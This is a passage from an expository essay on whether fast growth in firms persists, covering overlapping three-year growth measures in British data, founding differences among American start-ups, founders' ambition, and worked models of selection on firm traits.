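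Accounting dates probably explain some of the other departures from chance. The most common sequence was one year in the bottom third followed by three in the middle, and the third most common was one year in the top third followed by three in the middle. If two firms have the same steady monthly sales, but one opens in January and the other in December, the first firm's annual sales stay flat in its second calendar year while the second firm's rise twelvefold. Both firms then settle into the middle third.

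Derbyshire and Garnsey, the main critics of the theory, accepted that growth paths are roughly random but still thought gambling was a poor analogy for entrepreneurship. Counting how often each growth sequence occurs cannot settle their objection, because it is about what entrepreneurs do.

### High growth in Britain

The strongest claims for persistence come from *High-growth firms* (2026), by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). It uses official records from the late 1990s to 2024 and compares several definitions of high growth. The main one, from the OECD, requires a firm to start with at least ten employees and increase their number by an average of at least 20% a year for three years, or 73% in total. Another applies the same threshold to sales. A much looser one includes any firm whose sales and employment both grow over three years, with sales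 growing faster.

Of firms that survived to the age of five, only 3.5% ever met the OECD definition of high growth for employment, and about 6% met the one for sales. High-growth firms spent about 15% of their recorded lives growing fast, in continuous periods that lasted 4.5 years on average. After a first period of high employment growth, about 75% of firms met at least one of the three definitions again. The figure was 62% after a first period of high sales growth and 54% after a first period under the looser definition. The CMA concludes that a first period of high growth is "a strong predictor of future growth".

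These figures seem to contradict the Swedish ones, but much of the difference comes from how the CMA counts. It checks each year whether a firm has grown fast enough over the previous three years. Successive checks therefore share two of their three years. If g(t) is growth in year t, the two three-year growth rates are

G(t) = g(t) + g(t−1) + g(t−2)

G(t+1) = g(t+1) + g(t) + g(t−1)

Three-year growth rates measured one year apart share two years, so they are correlated even if growth doesn't persist at all. If yearly growth is independent with variance σ², each three-year rate has variance 3σ² and their covariance is 2σ², which gives a correlation of 2/3. If yearly growth is also normally distributed, about 44% of the firms in the top tenth for three-year growth would be there again the next year, compared with 10% if the two periods didn't overlap.

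Heavy tails strengthen the effect, because a single exceptional year can put a firm over the threshold. For example, a firm could cross it by growing only once, from 20 to 36 employees.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 20 | 20 | 20 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Growth over three years | | | | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| High growth? | | | | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

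The firm meets the OECD definition in three successive years. The CMA treats two successive qualifying years as a four-year episode of high growth and three as a five-year episode, so this firm has a five-year episode. It also counts as a firm whose first high-growth period was followed by another.

Under this method, every episode lasts at least three years, and an average of 4.5 years corresponds to two and a half qualifying years. A single jump, with no change before or after it, would produce three qualifying years, so the average length is not evidence that growth itself continues for several years.

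The 15% figure seems to count only qualifying years, because a 4.5-year episode would be 15% of a 30-year life, and the records don't go back that far. If high-growth firms average two and a half qualifying years, and these make up 15% of their recorded lives, the firms have about 17 years of records and their episodes span roughly a quarter of that time. Neither the number of qualifying years nor the length of an episode measures how many individual years had fast growth. The firm in the table has three qualifying years and a five-year episode, but grew in only one year.

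Firms also stay in high growth at close to the rate that single jumps would produce. A single jump appears in three successive annual checks, and the firm qualifies again the year after each of the first two, so two thirds of qualifying observations would have a successor. In the British data, more than a third of the observations of high employment growth had no successor under any of the three definitions, and about half of the observations of the other two types had none.

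### What remains after removing the overlap

The CMA does not report how often firms qualify as high-growth in two three-year periods that don't overlap. However, a minority of high-growth firms had episodes of six years or more, which require at least four successive qualifying years. The first and last of those years are at least three years apart, so the three-year periods ending in them don't overlap, and these firms did repeat their growth.

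Among firms that repeated high employment growth, 86% had no gap between their high-growth years, so overlap between the three-year periods used to measure growth could account for many of the repeats. Fewer than 20% of firms with high employment growth had more than one separate episode. The CMA cites an earlier British study in which fast-growing firms made up about 6% of firms with ten or more employees. If each firm had a 6% chance of qualifying in any three-year period, it would have a 22% chance of qualifying at least once in the next four periods. This comparison is rough, since many firms close or reach the end of the records sooner, but it gives no sign that separate episodes are more common than chance would produce.

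The base rate also matters for the CMA's evidence on very small firms. Firms that start with fewer than ten employees and add at least eight in three years count as fast-growing "micro" firms. In the year after their last in this category, more than 17% met the OECD definition for employment, compared with fewer than 2% of all firms. The two growth periods again share two years. Also, most British firms have fewer than ten employees and cannot meet the OECD definition until they grow, whereas a micro firm that has just added eight people is often large enough already. A fairer comparison would use other firms of the same size.

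Some of the recorded growth may not be real. The CMA warns that from 2015 the statistical office began replacing outdated sales figures for small firms with current tax data. If a firm's old figure was too low, its sales would seem to jump, and it could then count as growing fast for three successive years. The records also do not separate acquisitions from other growth. The CMA gives two figures for how often fast employment growth is repeated, 60% in one passage and about 44% in another, and does not explain the difference.

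Studies that compare separate years find that fast-growing firms repeat their growth only slightly more often than expected by chance. The first two rates in this table are the yearly averages implied by the long runs in those studies.

| Study | Meaning of fast growth | Chance of repeating | By luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, listed American firms | Sales growth above the median | 60% | 50% |
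| Schneck and colleagues, young German firms | Sales growth in the top third | 40% | 33% |
| Capasso and colleagues, Dutch manufacturers | Employment growth in the top tenth | 11% | 10% |

These small advantages add up over time. Raising the yearly chance from 50% to 60% doubles the number of five-year runs and makes ten-year runs about five times as common. Growth can also sound more or less repeatable depending on the threshold, since a good firm is unlikely to return to the top tenth but even a lucky one is likely to beat the median again.

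Erhardt (2018), in *Does high growth persist?*, argues from data on Bulgarian firms that the answer can also depend on the formula used for growth. A firm that goes from 10 employees to 20 and then to 30 has repeated its growth in number of jobs, but its percentage growth has fallen from 100% to 50%. To keep meeting the OECD threshold, a firm with ten employees would have to add about seven in the first three years, 13 in the next three and 22 in the three after that.

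The Swedish and British findings are therefore largely compatible. Large expansions often take more than one year, and measuring growth over three years makes them look even longer. When the measurement periods do not overlap, most high-growth firms do not repeat their fast growth. New ventures are a partial exception, and a few other firms keep growing fast for many years.

### Can anyone pick the repeaters in advance?

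Traits common among high-growth firms do not necessarily help predict growth. In the British data, high-growth firms invested more, had higher markups, operated from more sites and scored better on management practices. But when the CMA compared firms about to enter their first high-growth episode with others of similar size and age in the same industry, most of these differences were small or statistically weak. Higher investment and additional sites tended to appear only after growth had started, which suggests they are part of the expansion rather than a cause of it.

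Management was an exception, because firms that later grew fast already had better management scores. But the survey behind the scores covers only three years, and the CMA found little evidence that a change in management quality determines when a firm starts to grow. In data on payments between organisations, firms that received a larger share of their income from central government were more likely to start growing fast the next year. The CMA describes these data as experimental and the results as suggestive.

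Daunfeldt, Halvarsson and Mihaescu (2016) found that high-growth firms in Sweden had low profits and weak finances before their rapid growth, and suggest that this may be why so few sustain it. The finding would also fit firms recovering from a slump.

These comparisons concern which firms start to grow fast, whereas Schneck and colleagues studied which young German firms stayed in the top third for all four years. The average chance was 2.2%. It was about 1.6 percentage points lower in hotels and restaurants than in manufacturing, and about 1.1 points lower for a firm that started with ten times the sales of another. Both differences are large relative to 2.2%, but they may partly reflect the method. Schneck and colleagues ranked each firm against its whole cohort, so a boom in one industry would raise the rankings of its firms, and a firm that opened late in the year would have low first-year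 sales and then appear to grow fast. Even with any help from these effects, the model's pseudo R-squared, a rough measure of how much better it predicts than the average rate alone, was only 0.016.

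## Do lasting differences between firms hide under the noise?

Most firms do not repeat fast growth, and one year's growth is a poor predictor of the next. Firms could still differ in lasting ways that are hard to detect in yearly growth rates. In *The Nature of Firm Growth*, Sterk, Sedláček and Pugsley (2021) instead studied how firms' sizes at different ages are related. They conclude that most of the variation in how American start-ups grow comes from ex ante differences, which are fixed when firms start, rather than from later persistent shocks.

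Their data come from a US Census Bureau database that covers nearly all private employers. They followed firms born between 1979 and 1993 from start-up (age 0) to age 19, and measured size as the logarithm of the number of employees each March. They removed the effects of birth year and narrowly defined industry, so the remaining differences do not simply reflect that car makers employ more people than plumbing firms. Their main results cover firms that survived at least 19 years, but the correlations are almost the same when they include firms that closed.

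The *Online Appendix to "The Nature of Firm Growth"* gives the covariance of firm size between every pair of ages. The table below converts these covariances into correlations between a firm's size at age 0 and its size at later ages, and compares them with two simple alternatives.

| Age | Actual correlation with size at age 0 | If growth were independent every year | If size lost its link to the past at a steady rate |
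|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| 19 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The correlation between a firm's starting size and its later size drops quickly at first and then levels off, as we would expect if part of starting size is temporary and part reflects something that lasts. If growth were independent every year, as in the strong form of Gibrat's law, the correlation would fall only because later shocks add variance. If the link to past size instead weakened by a fixed proportion each year, the correlation would soon be close to zero.

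### Splitting size into founding profile and later shocks

Sterk and colleagues fitted a model in which each firm has a founding profile, the path its size would follow if nothing unexpected happened. With their estimates for surviving firms, the logarithm of size at age a is

ln n(a) = m + 0.218^(a+1) · p + 0.832^(a+1) · q + w(a) + z(a)

The first three terms are the founding profile. The firm tends towards size m, and p and q are gaps between its starting point and m that close at different speeds. The last two terms are later shocks. The slow one, w, loses about 4% of its value each year and receives a new shock with a standard deviation of 0.255. The other, z, has a standard deviation of 0.272 and lasts only one year.

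According to the introduction of the 2019 working paper, ex ante differences between firms explain more than 90% of the variation in size in the first year. The estimate for age 0 is 85% if the total includes one-year noise and 92% if it doesn't. The share then falls to 58% at age five, 47% at ten and 40% at twenty.

These percentages describe size rather than growth, so a high one can be consistent with random growth. Under Gibrat's law, the effect of a firm's starting size never fades. With the variances in the census data, starting size would then explain 73% of the variation in size at age 19, even though no firm had better growth prospects than any other. The evidence against Gibrat's law is that the correlations first fall steeply and then flatten.

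"Ex ante" differences can include early events as well as founders' plans, because a firm may have been open for months before its first March count. The model assumes that shocks are no larger in the first year than in later ones, so if luck matters most in the opening months, some of it will look like a founding difference.

The estimate for age twenty also depends on the model, ranging from about 20% to 41% across the nine versions in the appendix. Most of the lower figures come from versions that fit the data less well. With twenty years of records, it is hard to tell a permanent difference from one that fades very slowly, and the correlation with first-year size was still falling a little at age 19. Estimates for separate industries are fairly consistent. For surviving firms at age twenty, most lie between 32% and 42%, with higher shares in arts and entertainment (52%) and in hotels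 and restaurants (57%).

A comparison of birth cohorts supports the idea that start-ups differ in their prospects from the beginning. Firms born before the mid-1980s grew faster as they aged than firms born later. Sterk and colleagues reason that a change in later shocks would have affected firms of every cohort at the same time, so they attribute the difference to the kinds of firms being founded.

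### Why yearly growth misses these differences

Suppose a firm has already reached the size it tends towards, so that its size is s(t) = m + x(t), where x(t) is the effect of shocks. Its growth is then

g(t) = s(t) − s(t−1) = x(t) − x(t−1)

The lasting part, m, cancels out of the growth rate. One firm may tend towards ten employees and another towards a thousand, but if their shocks are alike, their growth rates are too. Correlations between yearly growth rates therefore contain no information about m. Sizes many years apart are correlated mainly because of m, since most of the shocks have faded by then.

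The same census data illustrate this. Let C(a, b) be the covariance of log size at ages a and b. The covariance between growth from age 10 to 11 and growth from age 11 to 12 is

C(11,12) − C(11,11) − C(10,12) + C(10,11) = 1.017 − 1.094 − 0.968 + 0.998 = −0.047

Dividing by the variance of yearly growth, about 0.173, gives an autocorrelation of −0.27. The correlation between these firms' sizes at ages 10 and 19 is 0.75, but anyone who looked only at yearly growth would conclude that the firms tend to undo their gains.

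In this model, firms differ permanently in the size they tend towards, not in their growth rate. The standard deviation of m is 0.71, so a firm one standard deviation above the average tends towards about twice the average size. Once it gets there, it no longer tends to grow, like the low-cost firm in the model by Knudsen and colleagues. Only 13% of the slower-closing starting gap remains at age ten, so founding differences affect growth mainly in a firm's early years. This fits the Swedish finding that growth persists in new ventures but not in older firms.

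A few firms have much more growth ahead of them than the rest. Using a fuller model that includes entry and exit, Pugsley and colleagues estimated that 5.4% of start-ups had founding profiles that implied growth of at least 20% a year for five years and at least ten employees at some point. Without these firms, the average size of twenty-year-old firms would be more than a quarter lower. However, the model understates employment in very large, old firms, so it is less reliable for explaining how firms become that large.

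### How much a low autocorrelation can hide

Lasting differences in the growth rate itself would not cancel out, but they could still be nearly invisible from one year to the next. Suppose each firm's growth is g(t) = d + e(t), where d is a lasting advantage or disadvantage with a standard deviation of 0.03 across firms, and e(t) is independent yearly noise with a standard deviation of 0.20. Two years of a firm's growth have only d in common, so the autocorrelation is

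0.03² / (0.03² + 0.20²) = 0.0009 / 0.0409 = 0.022

Last year's growth then explains about 0.05% of the variance in this year's growth. Even modest errors in recorded size could hide a relationship this weak.

Over T years, however, the lasting part adds up to T·d, with variance 0.0009T², while the noise partly cancels and has variance 0.04T.

| Years | Variance from lasting differences | Variance from noise | Share from lasting differences |
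|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.04 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.0225 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 18% |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 31% |
| 40 | 1.44 | 1.60 | 47% |

After twenty years, lasting differences produce 31% of the variance in cumulative growth. A firm with a growth advantage of 0.03 a year is then 1.8 times as large, on average, as an otherwise similar firm with none. Luck still contributes more of the variance, and the two contributions would be equal only after 44 years.

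The example shows that a low autocorrelation can hide lasting differences between firms, but real firms probably do not grow this way for long. Among the surviving firms in the census data, the variance of log size rose by only 0.34 between ages 0 and 19. If starting size and later growth were unrelated, the lasting differences in the example would raise it by 0.32 over those 19 years and the noise by another 0.76. Something must therefore limit how far firm sizes spread apart. In the model by Sterk and colleagues, sizes stay closer together because each firm tends to return towards its own m.

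At age twenty, the two kinds of difference have similar effects on firm size. An advantage of one standard deviation adds 0.60 to log size if firms differ in growth rate and 0.71 if they differ in the size they tend towards. Their later effects are very different, because only an advantage in growth rate keeps widening the gap. This matters for selection too, since a trait that raises a firm's size only once gives it no continuing lead in growth.

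### Founders who want to stay small

Census records show that firms differ from the start, but not what those differences are. Pugsley and colleagues note that identifying them would take richer data on things like founders' skills, business plans and finances. Founders clearly differ in how much they want their firms to grow, so this may be one of the differences.

Hurst and Pugsley (2011), in *What Do Small Businesses Do?*, used a survey that screened 31,845 Americans in 2005 and found 1,214 who were starting a business. Interviewers asked whether they wanted the business to be "as large as possible" or of a size they could manage themselves or with a few key employees. Only 24% wanted it as large as possible. The median founder expected to have four employees after five years, while a quarter expected no more than one and a tenth expected at least 29.

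Founders also explained in their own words why they were starting a business. About half mentioned benefits other than money, such as being their own boss or setting their own hours, and 41% mentioned a good business idea or a new product (they could give two reasons). Founders who mentioned only an idea or product were 8.3 percentage points more likely to want a large business than those who mentioned only non-financial benefits. This modest gap was not statistically significant among the 602 founders who already had revenue.

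The survey is much weaker evidence that these wishes affect growth. Hurst and Pugsley write in their introduction that businesses started for reasons other than innovation were less likely to grow. But they found no statistical difference in actual business size in 2010 between founders with different motives. Only 162 businesses still had revenue by then, and nearly all had at most one employee, so the comparison could hardly have detected an effect.

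Industry is another reason businesses stay small. Two thirds of American firms with fewer than 20 employees belong to just 40 of 294 industries, including law, plumbing, dentistry and hairdressing. Much of the work in these trades depends on the owner's own skill, and a larger firm may have little cost advantage. Hurst and Pugsley suggest that such trades may particularly attract people who value independence. Their later paper, *Wealth, Tastes, and Entrepreneurial Choice* (2016), uses a model to show how founders who care about benefits other than money end up in small-scale businesses.

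That makes the effect of motive hard to isolate. Researchers who ignore industry may credit ambition with growth that comes from a large market, but comparing founders only within an industry misses any effect ambition had on which industry they chose. The differences Sterk and colleagues measured remain after removing industry averages, so the contrast between dentists and manufacturers cannot explain them. Ambition could explain them only to the extent that it varies among founders in the same industry.

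### Does ambition come before growth?

To see whether ambition precedes growth, researchers have to ask managers about their plans and then wait. Delmar and Wiklund (2008), in *The Effect of Small Business Managers' Growth Motivation on Firm Growth*, interviewed managers in two samples of small Swedish firms by telephone and analysed the answers with cross-lagged regression. In its simplest form, this method estimates two equations:

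growth(2) = a₁ + b₁ · growth(1) + c₁ · motivation(1) + error

motivation(2) = a₂ + b₂ · motivation(1) + c₂ · growth(1) + error

The numbers 1 and 2 stand for an earlier and a later period. If c₁ is positive, then among firms that had grown equally fast before, those whose managers wanted more growth went on to grow faster. If c₂ is positive, success made managers more ambitious.

Delmar and Wiklund found that motivation predicted later growth in employment, but they found only partial support for the same effect on sales. Motivation may affect hiring more directly because managers decide how many people to employ, whereas sales depend on customers. According to Innovations Report's *Motivation of Small Business Managers Affects Firm Growth*, motivation remained relatively stable over time, though earlier outcomes partly affected it. This stability makes growth-seeking a plausible lasting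 difference between firms, but some of the ambition of successful managers is a result of their success.

The effect also appears outside Sweden and with other methods. In *Growth and Growth Intentions*, Levie and Autio (2013) combined 13 studies that measured owners' intentions first and growth later, excluding those that relied on hindsight. Among established businesses, they found that intentions had a "small to medium" positive effect on both sales and employment growth. By the usual convention, a small effect is a correlation of about 0.1 and a medium one about 0.3, so intentions would account for roughly 1% to 9% of the variation in later growth.

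Measuring ambition before growth does not prove that ambition causes growth. An owner who has just developed a promising product, or is about to sign a large customer, has good reason to report higher ambitions. If the firm then grows because of the product or the customer, the stated ambition only predicted the growth. Controlling for past growth doesn't remove this problem, because past growth doesn't reflect the new opportunity.

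### What founders' early choices reveal

Another approach is to look at what founders do instead of asking what they want. *The State of American Entrepreneurship* (Guzman and Stern, 2016) used business registrations from 32 US states between 1988 and 2014 to estimate how promising each new firm was. It counted a firm as successful if it was listed on a stock exchange or acquired within six years.

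Some features visible at or soon after registration strongly predicted success, with the other features in the model held constant (Guzman and Stern, supplementary materials).

| Feature | Odds of a listing or acquisition, relative to firms without it |
|---|---|
| Registered in Delaware | 18.2 |
| Owns a trademark | 4.0 |
| Registered as a corporation | 3.3 |
| Short name | 2.5 |
| Named after the founder | 0.3 |

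These ratios are much larger than any in the studies of yearly growth, but they concern a very rare outcome. If a firm has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, multiplying its odds by 18 still leaves the chance below 1%. Founding features can therefore be used to rule out firms with no realistic chance of success, but not to predict which of the others will succeed.

Catalini, Guzman and Stern (2019), in *Passive Versus Active Growth*, used choices such as registering in Delaware to study founders who actively pursue growth, as opposed to those who passively learn how good their firm is. This is plausible because Delaware's company law is familiar to outside investors, so a founder who hopes to raise millions has more reason to register there than one who plans to run a small local business.

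The firms might succeed only because these choices attract investors. *Hidden in Plain Sight* examines this by first estimating which founding features predict venture capital, the money that specialised investors put into young firms in return for part ownership. The same features also predicted success among firms that never received venture capital, so investors' money cannot be the whole explanation. However, the model of who receives venture capital is explicitly non-causal.

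The choices still do not distinguish ambition from opportunity. A founder with a valuable invention needs a trademark and outside investors, so takes the same steps as one who just wants to build something big. The measure of success also shows only imperfectly whether founders seek growth, since a founder may hope to sell the company early rather than run a large one.

### Ambition, opportunity or success?

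Ideas, technology and market size could all produce the lasting differences that Sterk and colleagues found, even if every founder were equally ambitious. In their fuller model, firms differ in demand for their products, not in what their owners want. They point out that differences in productivity would produce the same employment figures. Differences in ambition would too, in principle, because the census records only how many people a firm employs, not why it hired them.

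Better data show that demand and productivity affect firm growth. *Demand or productivity* uses Italian records that include firms' own prices, so it can distinguish stronger demand for a firm's product from an improvement in its efficiency. Shocks to demand and productivity were equally important for growth. But firms grew much less in response than expected if they could adjust freely, and the paper suggests this is because they have difficulty reorganising. A firm that does not take up an opportunity may therefore be unable to expand rather than unwilling.

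Ambition and opportunity may also lead to one another. *How young firms achieve growth* (McKelvie, Brattström and Wennberg, 2017) found that, in a sample of 282 Swedish firms, growth-oriented firms grew partly by launching new products and through informal innovation, but not through formal research and development. If ambition leads managers to look for new products, a study that holds products constant will underestimate the effect of ambition. Ignoring products will overestimate that effect if having a good product makes managers ambitious.

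Even a modest effect of ambition could matter if it were causal and lasted. Suppose ambition has a correlation of 0.2 with growth over the next five years, halfway between a small and a medium effect, and yearly noise again has a standard deviation of 0.20. One standard deviation of ambition would then add about 0.018 to yearly growth. This would produce a yearly autocorrelation of only 0.008, but if each firm's ambition and its effect stayed the same for twenty years, ambition would account for 14% of the variance in cumulative growth. If ambition only changes the size at which a firm settles, its contribution would stop increasing once the firm reached that size. The studies of motivation do not follow firms long enough to distinguish these cases.

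## Can selection act on a trait when growth is this noisy?

An ambitious owner might add about 0.02 to a firm's yearly growth, while luck typically moves that growth by more than ten times as much in either direction. Nobody could detect an effect that small in a single firm's accounts, but selection acts on a whole population of firms, where luck partly averages out.

Selection occurs when a trait becomes more common because organizations that have it grow more, survive longer or attract more imitators. It requires that organizations differ in the trait, that they keep it or pass it on, and that it affects how much they grow, how long they survive or how often others copy them. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, call these conditions variation, inheritance and selection, and argue that they apply to firms as well as to organisms, although the mechanisms are very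 different. If owners lose their ambition once their firms are established, for example, the inheritance condition fails. Ambitious firms may still become large, but ambition will not become more common, because the large firms no longer have it.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price published a formula for evolutionary biology that separates selection from other causes of change. Andersen and Holm (2014), in *The signs of change in economic evolution*, apply it to firms. Suppose researchers measure every firm's size and trait on two dates. The average trait, weighted by firm size, changes by

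Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + E(ωΔz)

Here z is a firm's trait on the first date and Δz is the change in that trait by the second. Relative fitness, ω, is the firm's growth factor divided by that of the whole population, so a firm with ω = 1.25 has raised its share of the total by a quarter. Cov is the covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, and E is an average. Cov and E both weight firms by their initial shares.

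Take three invented firms and score their growth-seeking from 0 to 10.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, first date | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Size, second date | 42 | 48 | 30 | 120 |
| Relative fitness ω | 0.875 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Growth-seeking, first date | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4.40 |
| Growth-seeking, second date | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4.45 |

Cov(ω, z) is the selection effect. Firm A contributes 0.4 × (−0.125) × (−2.4) = 0.12, firm B contributes nothing because it grew as fast as the population, and firm C contributes 0.2 × 0.25 × 3.6 = 0.18. Selection alone would have raised the average by 0.30.

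E(ωΔz) is the effect of changes within firms. Only firm C changed, so this is 0.2 × 1.25 × (−1) = −0.25. The average rose by only 0.05 because firm C, the most growth-seeking firm, grew the most but also became less growth-seeking.

The selection effect can also be written as β · Var(z), where Var(z) is the variance of the trait and β is how much relative fitness rises with each point of it. In the example, Var(z) is 5.04 and β is about 0.06. Andersen and Holm describe variance as the fuel of selection. As the firms with the highest scores come to dominate, the remaining firms become more alike, and selection stops unless innovation or new firms introduce new differences. Selection can also reduce the variance without changing the mean, as when the most timid and the most aggressive firms both grow more slowly than the rest.

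To apply the formula, Andersen and Holm divide a merged firm between its predecessors in proportion to their initial sizes, and they add separate terms for firms that enter or close. The selection effect also includes luck. It would be the same if Firm C had grown because a competitor's factory burned down. A covariance also doesn't isolate the trait that matters, because selection on one trait can strengthen, limit or be mistaken for selection on another. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe therefore extend the method to several traits at once. If growth-seeking firms also tend to be young, some of the apparent selection for growth-seeking may be the faster growth of young firms.

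### How firms keep their traits

Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, argued that a firm's traits persist through its routines, the regular ways in which it sets prices, hires people or decides on investments. They compared routines to genes. New employees learn the existing routines, which can therefore outlast the founder and everyone else in the firm. In their theory, profitable firms expand, while unprofitable firms contract and are more likely to search for new routines. Successful firms therefore tend to keep their routines, whether or not those routines caused the success.

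A firm can make seeking growth a routine by setting yearly sales targets, tying managers' bonuses to revenue or keeping a budget for acquisitions. A founder's private wish to build something big is much less durable until it is built into routines like these.

Routines can also pass from one firm to another, but copying is imperfect. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that people copy one another's habits by imitating behaviour, unlike a gene, which copies its own code. The imitator may adopt the same behaviour for a different reason. A company that sees a rival prosper through acquisitions may start buying firms too, without caring about size for its own sake, and may stop as soon as the purchases disappoint.

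Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed in 1984 that selection makes organizations slow to change. Customers and investors prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To do both, an organization must reproduce much the same structure every day, which makes that structure hard to change. In *Cascading Organizational Change*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll list the four core features the original theory covered: mission, form of authority, basic technology and general marketing strategy. Under the theory, changing any of these should raise the risk of failure. They judge that later research generally supports the theory's basic insights.

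They also propose a mechanism in which a change in one unit puts other units out of line with it, so those must change too. When General Motors adopted a decentralised structure in 1920, it then had to revise its product policy, coordination and finances. Units that are busy reorganising miss opportunities, which drains the organisation's resources and makes it more likely to close. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004) use related assumptions to derive the theorem that the median level of inertia in a closed population rises over time.

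Inertia helps selection by keeping traits in place, but it would preserve a family firm's contentment with its size as much as another firm's desire to expand. Growth may also undermine the trait that produced it. Dosi and colleagues, in their study of American manufacturers, stress that a growing firm changes its internal "machinery" as well as its size. A founder who wanted the largest company in the industry may need to hand it over to professional managers who want something else, as in the example of firm C.

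Some characteristics of firms last. Dosi, Pereira and Virgillito (2015) report in *The footprint of evolutionary processes of learning and selection* that earlier studies put the autocorrelation of firms' productivity between 0.8 and 1. Delmar and Wiklund found that ambition was relatively stable among the Swedish managers they interviewed, but their study did not cover the decades that slow selection would need.

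### Luck in small and large populations

Suppose that one standard deviation of a trait adds 0.02 to a firm's yearly growth, close to the effect of ambition estimated earlier, and that the trait doesn't change over time. Suppose also that everything else affecting growth is noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. This noise level is realistic, since *Growth processes of Italian manufacturing firms*, by Coad, Rao and Tamagni, reports standard deviations of yearly sales growth between 0.22 and 0.25 for three years.

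Let zᵢ be firm i's trait, measured in standard deviations from the average, and eᵢ its noise. With N firms of equal size, the average trait shifts in one year by approximately

0.02 + (e₁z₁ + e₂z₂ + … + e_N z_N)/N

If the noise is unrelated to the trait, lucky firms are as likely to have a low z as a high one, so the second part is zero on average. Noise therefore does not reduce the expected effect of selection, but it makes the outcome uncertain, because in any given year the lucky firms will have a somewhat higher or lower average z than the others. The standard deviation of the resulting random shift is 0.25/√N.

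Over T years the expected shifts add up to 0.02T, while the random ones partly cancel and grow only to 0.25√(T/N). The two are equal when

T = (0.25/0.02)²/N ≈ 156/N

| Number of equal firms | Random shift in one year | Years until selection matches the noise | Chance that the average has risen after 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.079 | 16 | 60% | 79% |
| 100 | 0.025 | 1.6 | 79% | 99% |
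| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.16 | 99% | Nearly 100% |

The trait explains only 0.6% of the variation in yearly growth, yet among a thousand firms selection almost always outweighs chance within a year. With only ten firms, chance can easily outweigh selection for a decade or more. Selection is slow even in the largest population, where the trait's average moves by 0.02 standard deviations a year and so takes 50 years to move by one.

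Real firms differ in size, so the relevant N is the effective number of firms. As with the units within a firm, this is one divided by the sum of squared size shares. If one company in an industry of 1,000 firms has 30% of sales and the others divide the rest equally, the effective number is about 11. By the formula, selection would then need 14 years to match the noise.

That figure is too pessimistic, because large firms grow more steadily. The giant is 428 times as large as each of its rivals. If volatility is proportional to size to the power −0.2, as in the American data, and the small firms' volatility is 0.25, the giant's is only 0.074. If the giant's trait is one standard deviation from the average, the random shift is 0.023 a year, and selection matches it in little more than a year.

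Two other complications work against selection. First, firms that start at the same size become unequal as their luck accumulates. After 16 years of noise at 0.25 a year, the effective number of firms in a large population has fallen by almost two thirds. Second, firms that share a trait may also share their luck. Suppose growth-seeking firms borrow heavily, so that the yearly benefit of the trait varies with interest rates and has a standard deviation of 0.05 around its mean of 0.02. Because this variation affects all the growth-seeking firms at once, adding more firms does not average it out. Selection would need about six years to match it in a population of any size.

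### When firms drift back to the norm

Firms rarely keep a trait unchanged for decades. Suppose that each year they keep 90% of their deviation from a fixed norm, perhaps because new managers arrive with ordinary ambitions, and that new differences between firms keep the variance constant. If M is the average deviation from the norm, selection adds 0.02 to it each year and drift then removes a tenth of the total:

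M(next year) = 0.9 · [M(this year) + 0.02]

The average, M, stops changing at 0.9 × 0.02/0.1 = 0.18 standard deviations, and two thirds of this shift takes place in the first eleven years. The durability of a trait matters as much as its effect on growth. If firms kept 99% of their deviation instead of 90%, the limit would be 1.98, and if they kept half, it would be 0.02.

Because of drift, longer selection also cannot make up for having few firms. New differences between firms arise by chance, and they do not cancel out when there are only a few firms. With both these differences and the noise in growth included, the average across ten equal firms would have a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of about 0.36. It would be below the norm in nearly a third of years, however long selection continued. For a thousand firms, the standard deviation is about 0.04, and the average would almost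 never fall below the norm.

The ceiling depends on what firms drift towards. If they copy one another, they move towards the current average rather than a fixed norm. Copying makes firms more alike but does not pull the average back, so selection can continue as long as new variety appears. Imitation within an industry could produce a moving norm, whereas owners' widespread preference for a manageable business would act more like a fixed one.

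### A few very large jumps

The calculations so far use only the standard deviation of the noise, but growth rates have heavy tails. A logarithmic growth rate g multiplies a firm's size by a growth factor F = e^g. If g follows a Laplace distribution centred on zero with scale a, the chance that F exceeds some value y above 1 is

P(F > y) = P(g > ln y) = ½ · exp(−ln y / a) = ½ · y^(−1/a)

The growth factor therefore has a power-law tail with exponent 1/a. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a is about 0.18 and the exponent is about 5.7. One firm in a hundred doubles in a year, and one in 18,000 grows fivefold. If growth were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, fewer than one firm in ten billion would grow fivefold.

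An exponent of 5.7 is high enough for luck to average out across many firms, but the exponent may be too low for smaller and more volatile firms. In the data of Moran and colleagues, average volatility in the smallest size class was 1.22. A Laplace distribution with this standard deviation gives growth factors an exponent of only 1.16, and the variance of the growth factor is infinite at any exponent of 2 or less. The random shift then shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. With an exponent of 1.16, a hundred times as many firms would only about halve the shift, instead of dividing it by ten. Tails heavier than Laplace, which are common in the American data, slow the averaging further, although real firms cannot grow without limit.

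One firm's jump in size can outweigh two decades of selection. Suppose that one of ten equal firms grows tenfold while the others stay the same size. Its share of the total rises from 10% to 53%. If its trait is one standard deviation below the average, the size-weighted average falls by 0.47 standard deviations. Selection that raises the average by 0.02 standard deviations a year would take about 24 years to reverse that fall.

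Heavy tails have a different effect when selection works through survival, because a firm only needs to avoid being among the worst. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated industries of 50 firms, half with high skill (1) and half with low skill (0). A firm's performance was its skill plus luck. In each period, the worst-performing tenth closed and new firms replaced them, half with high skill.

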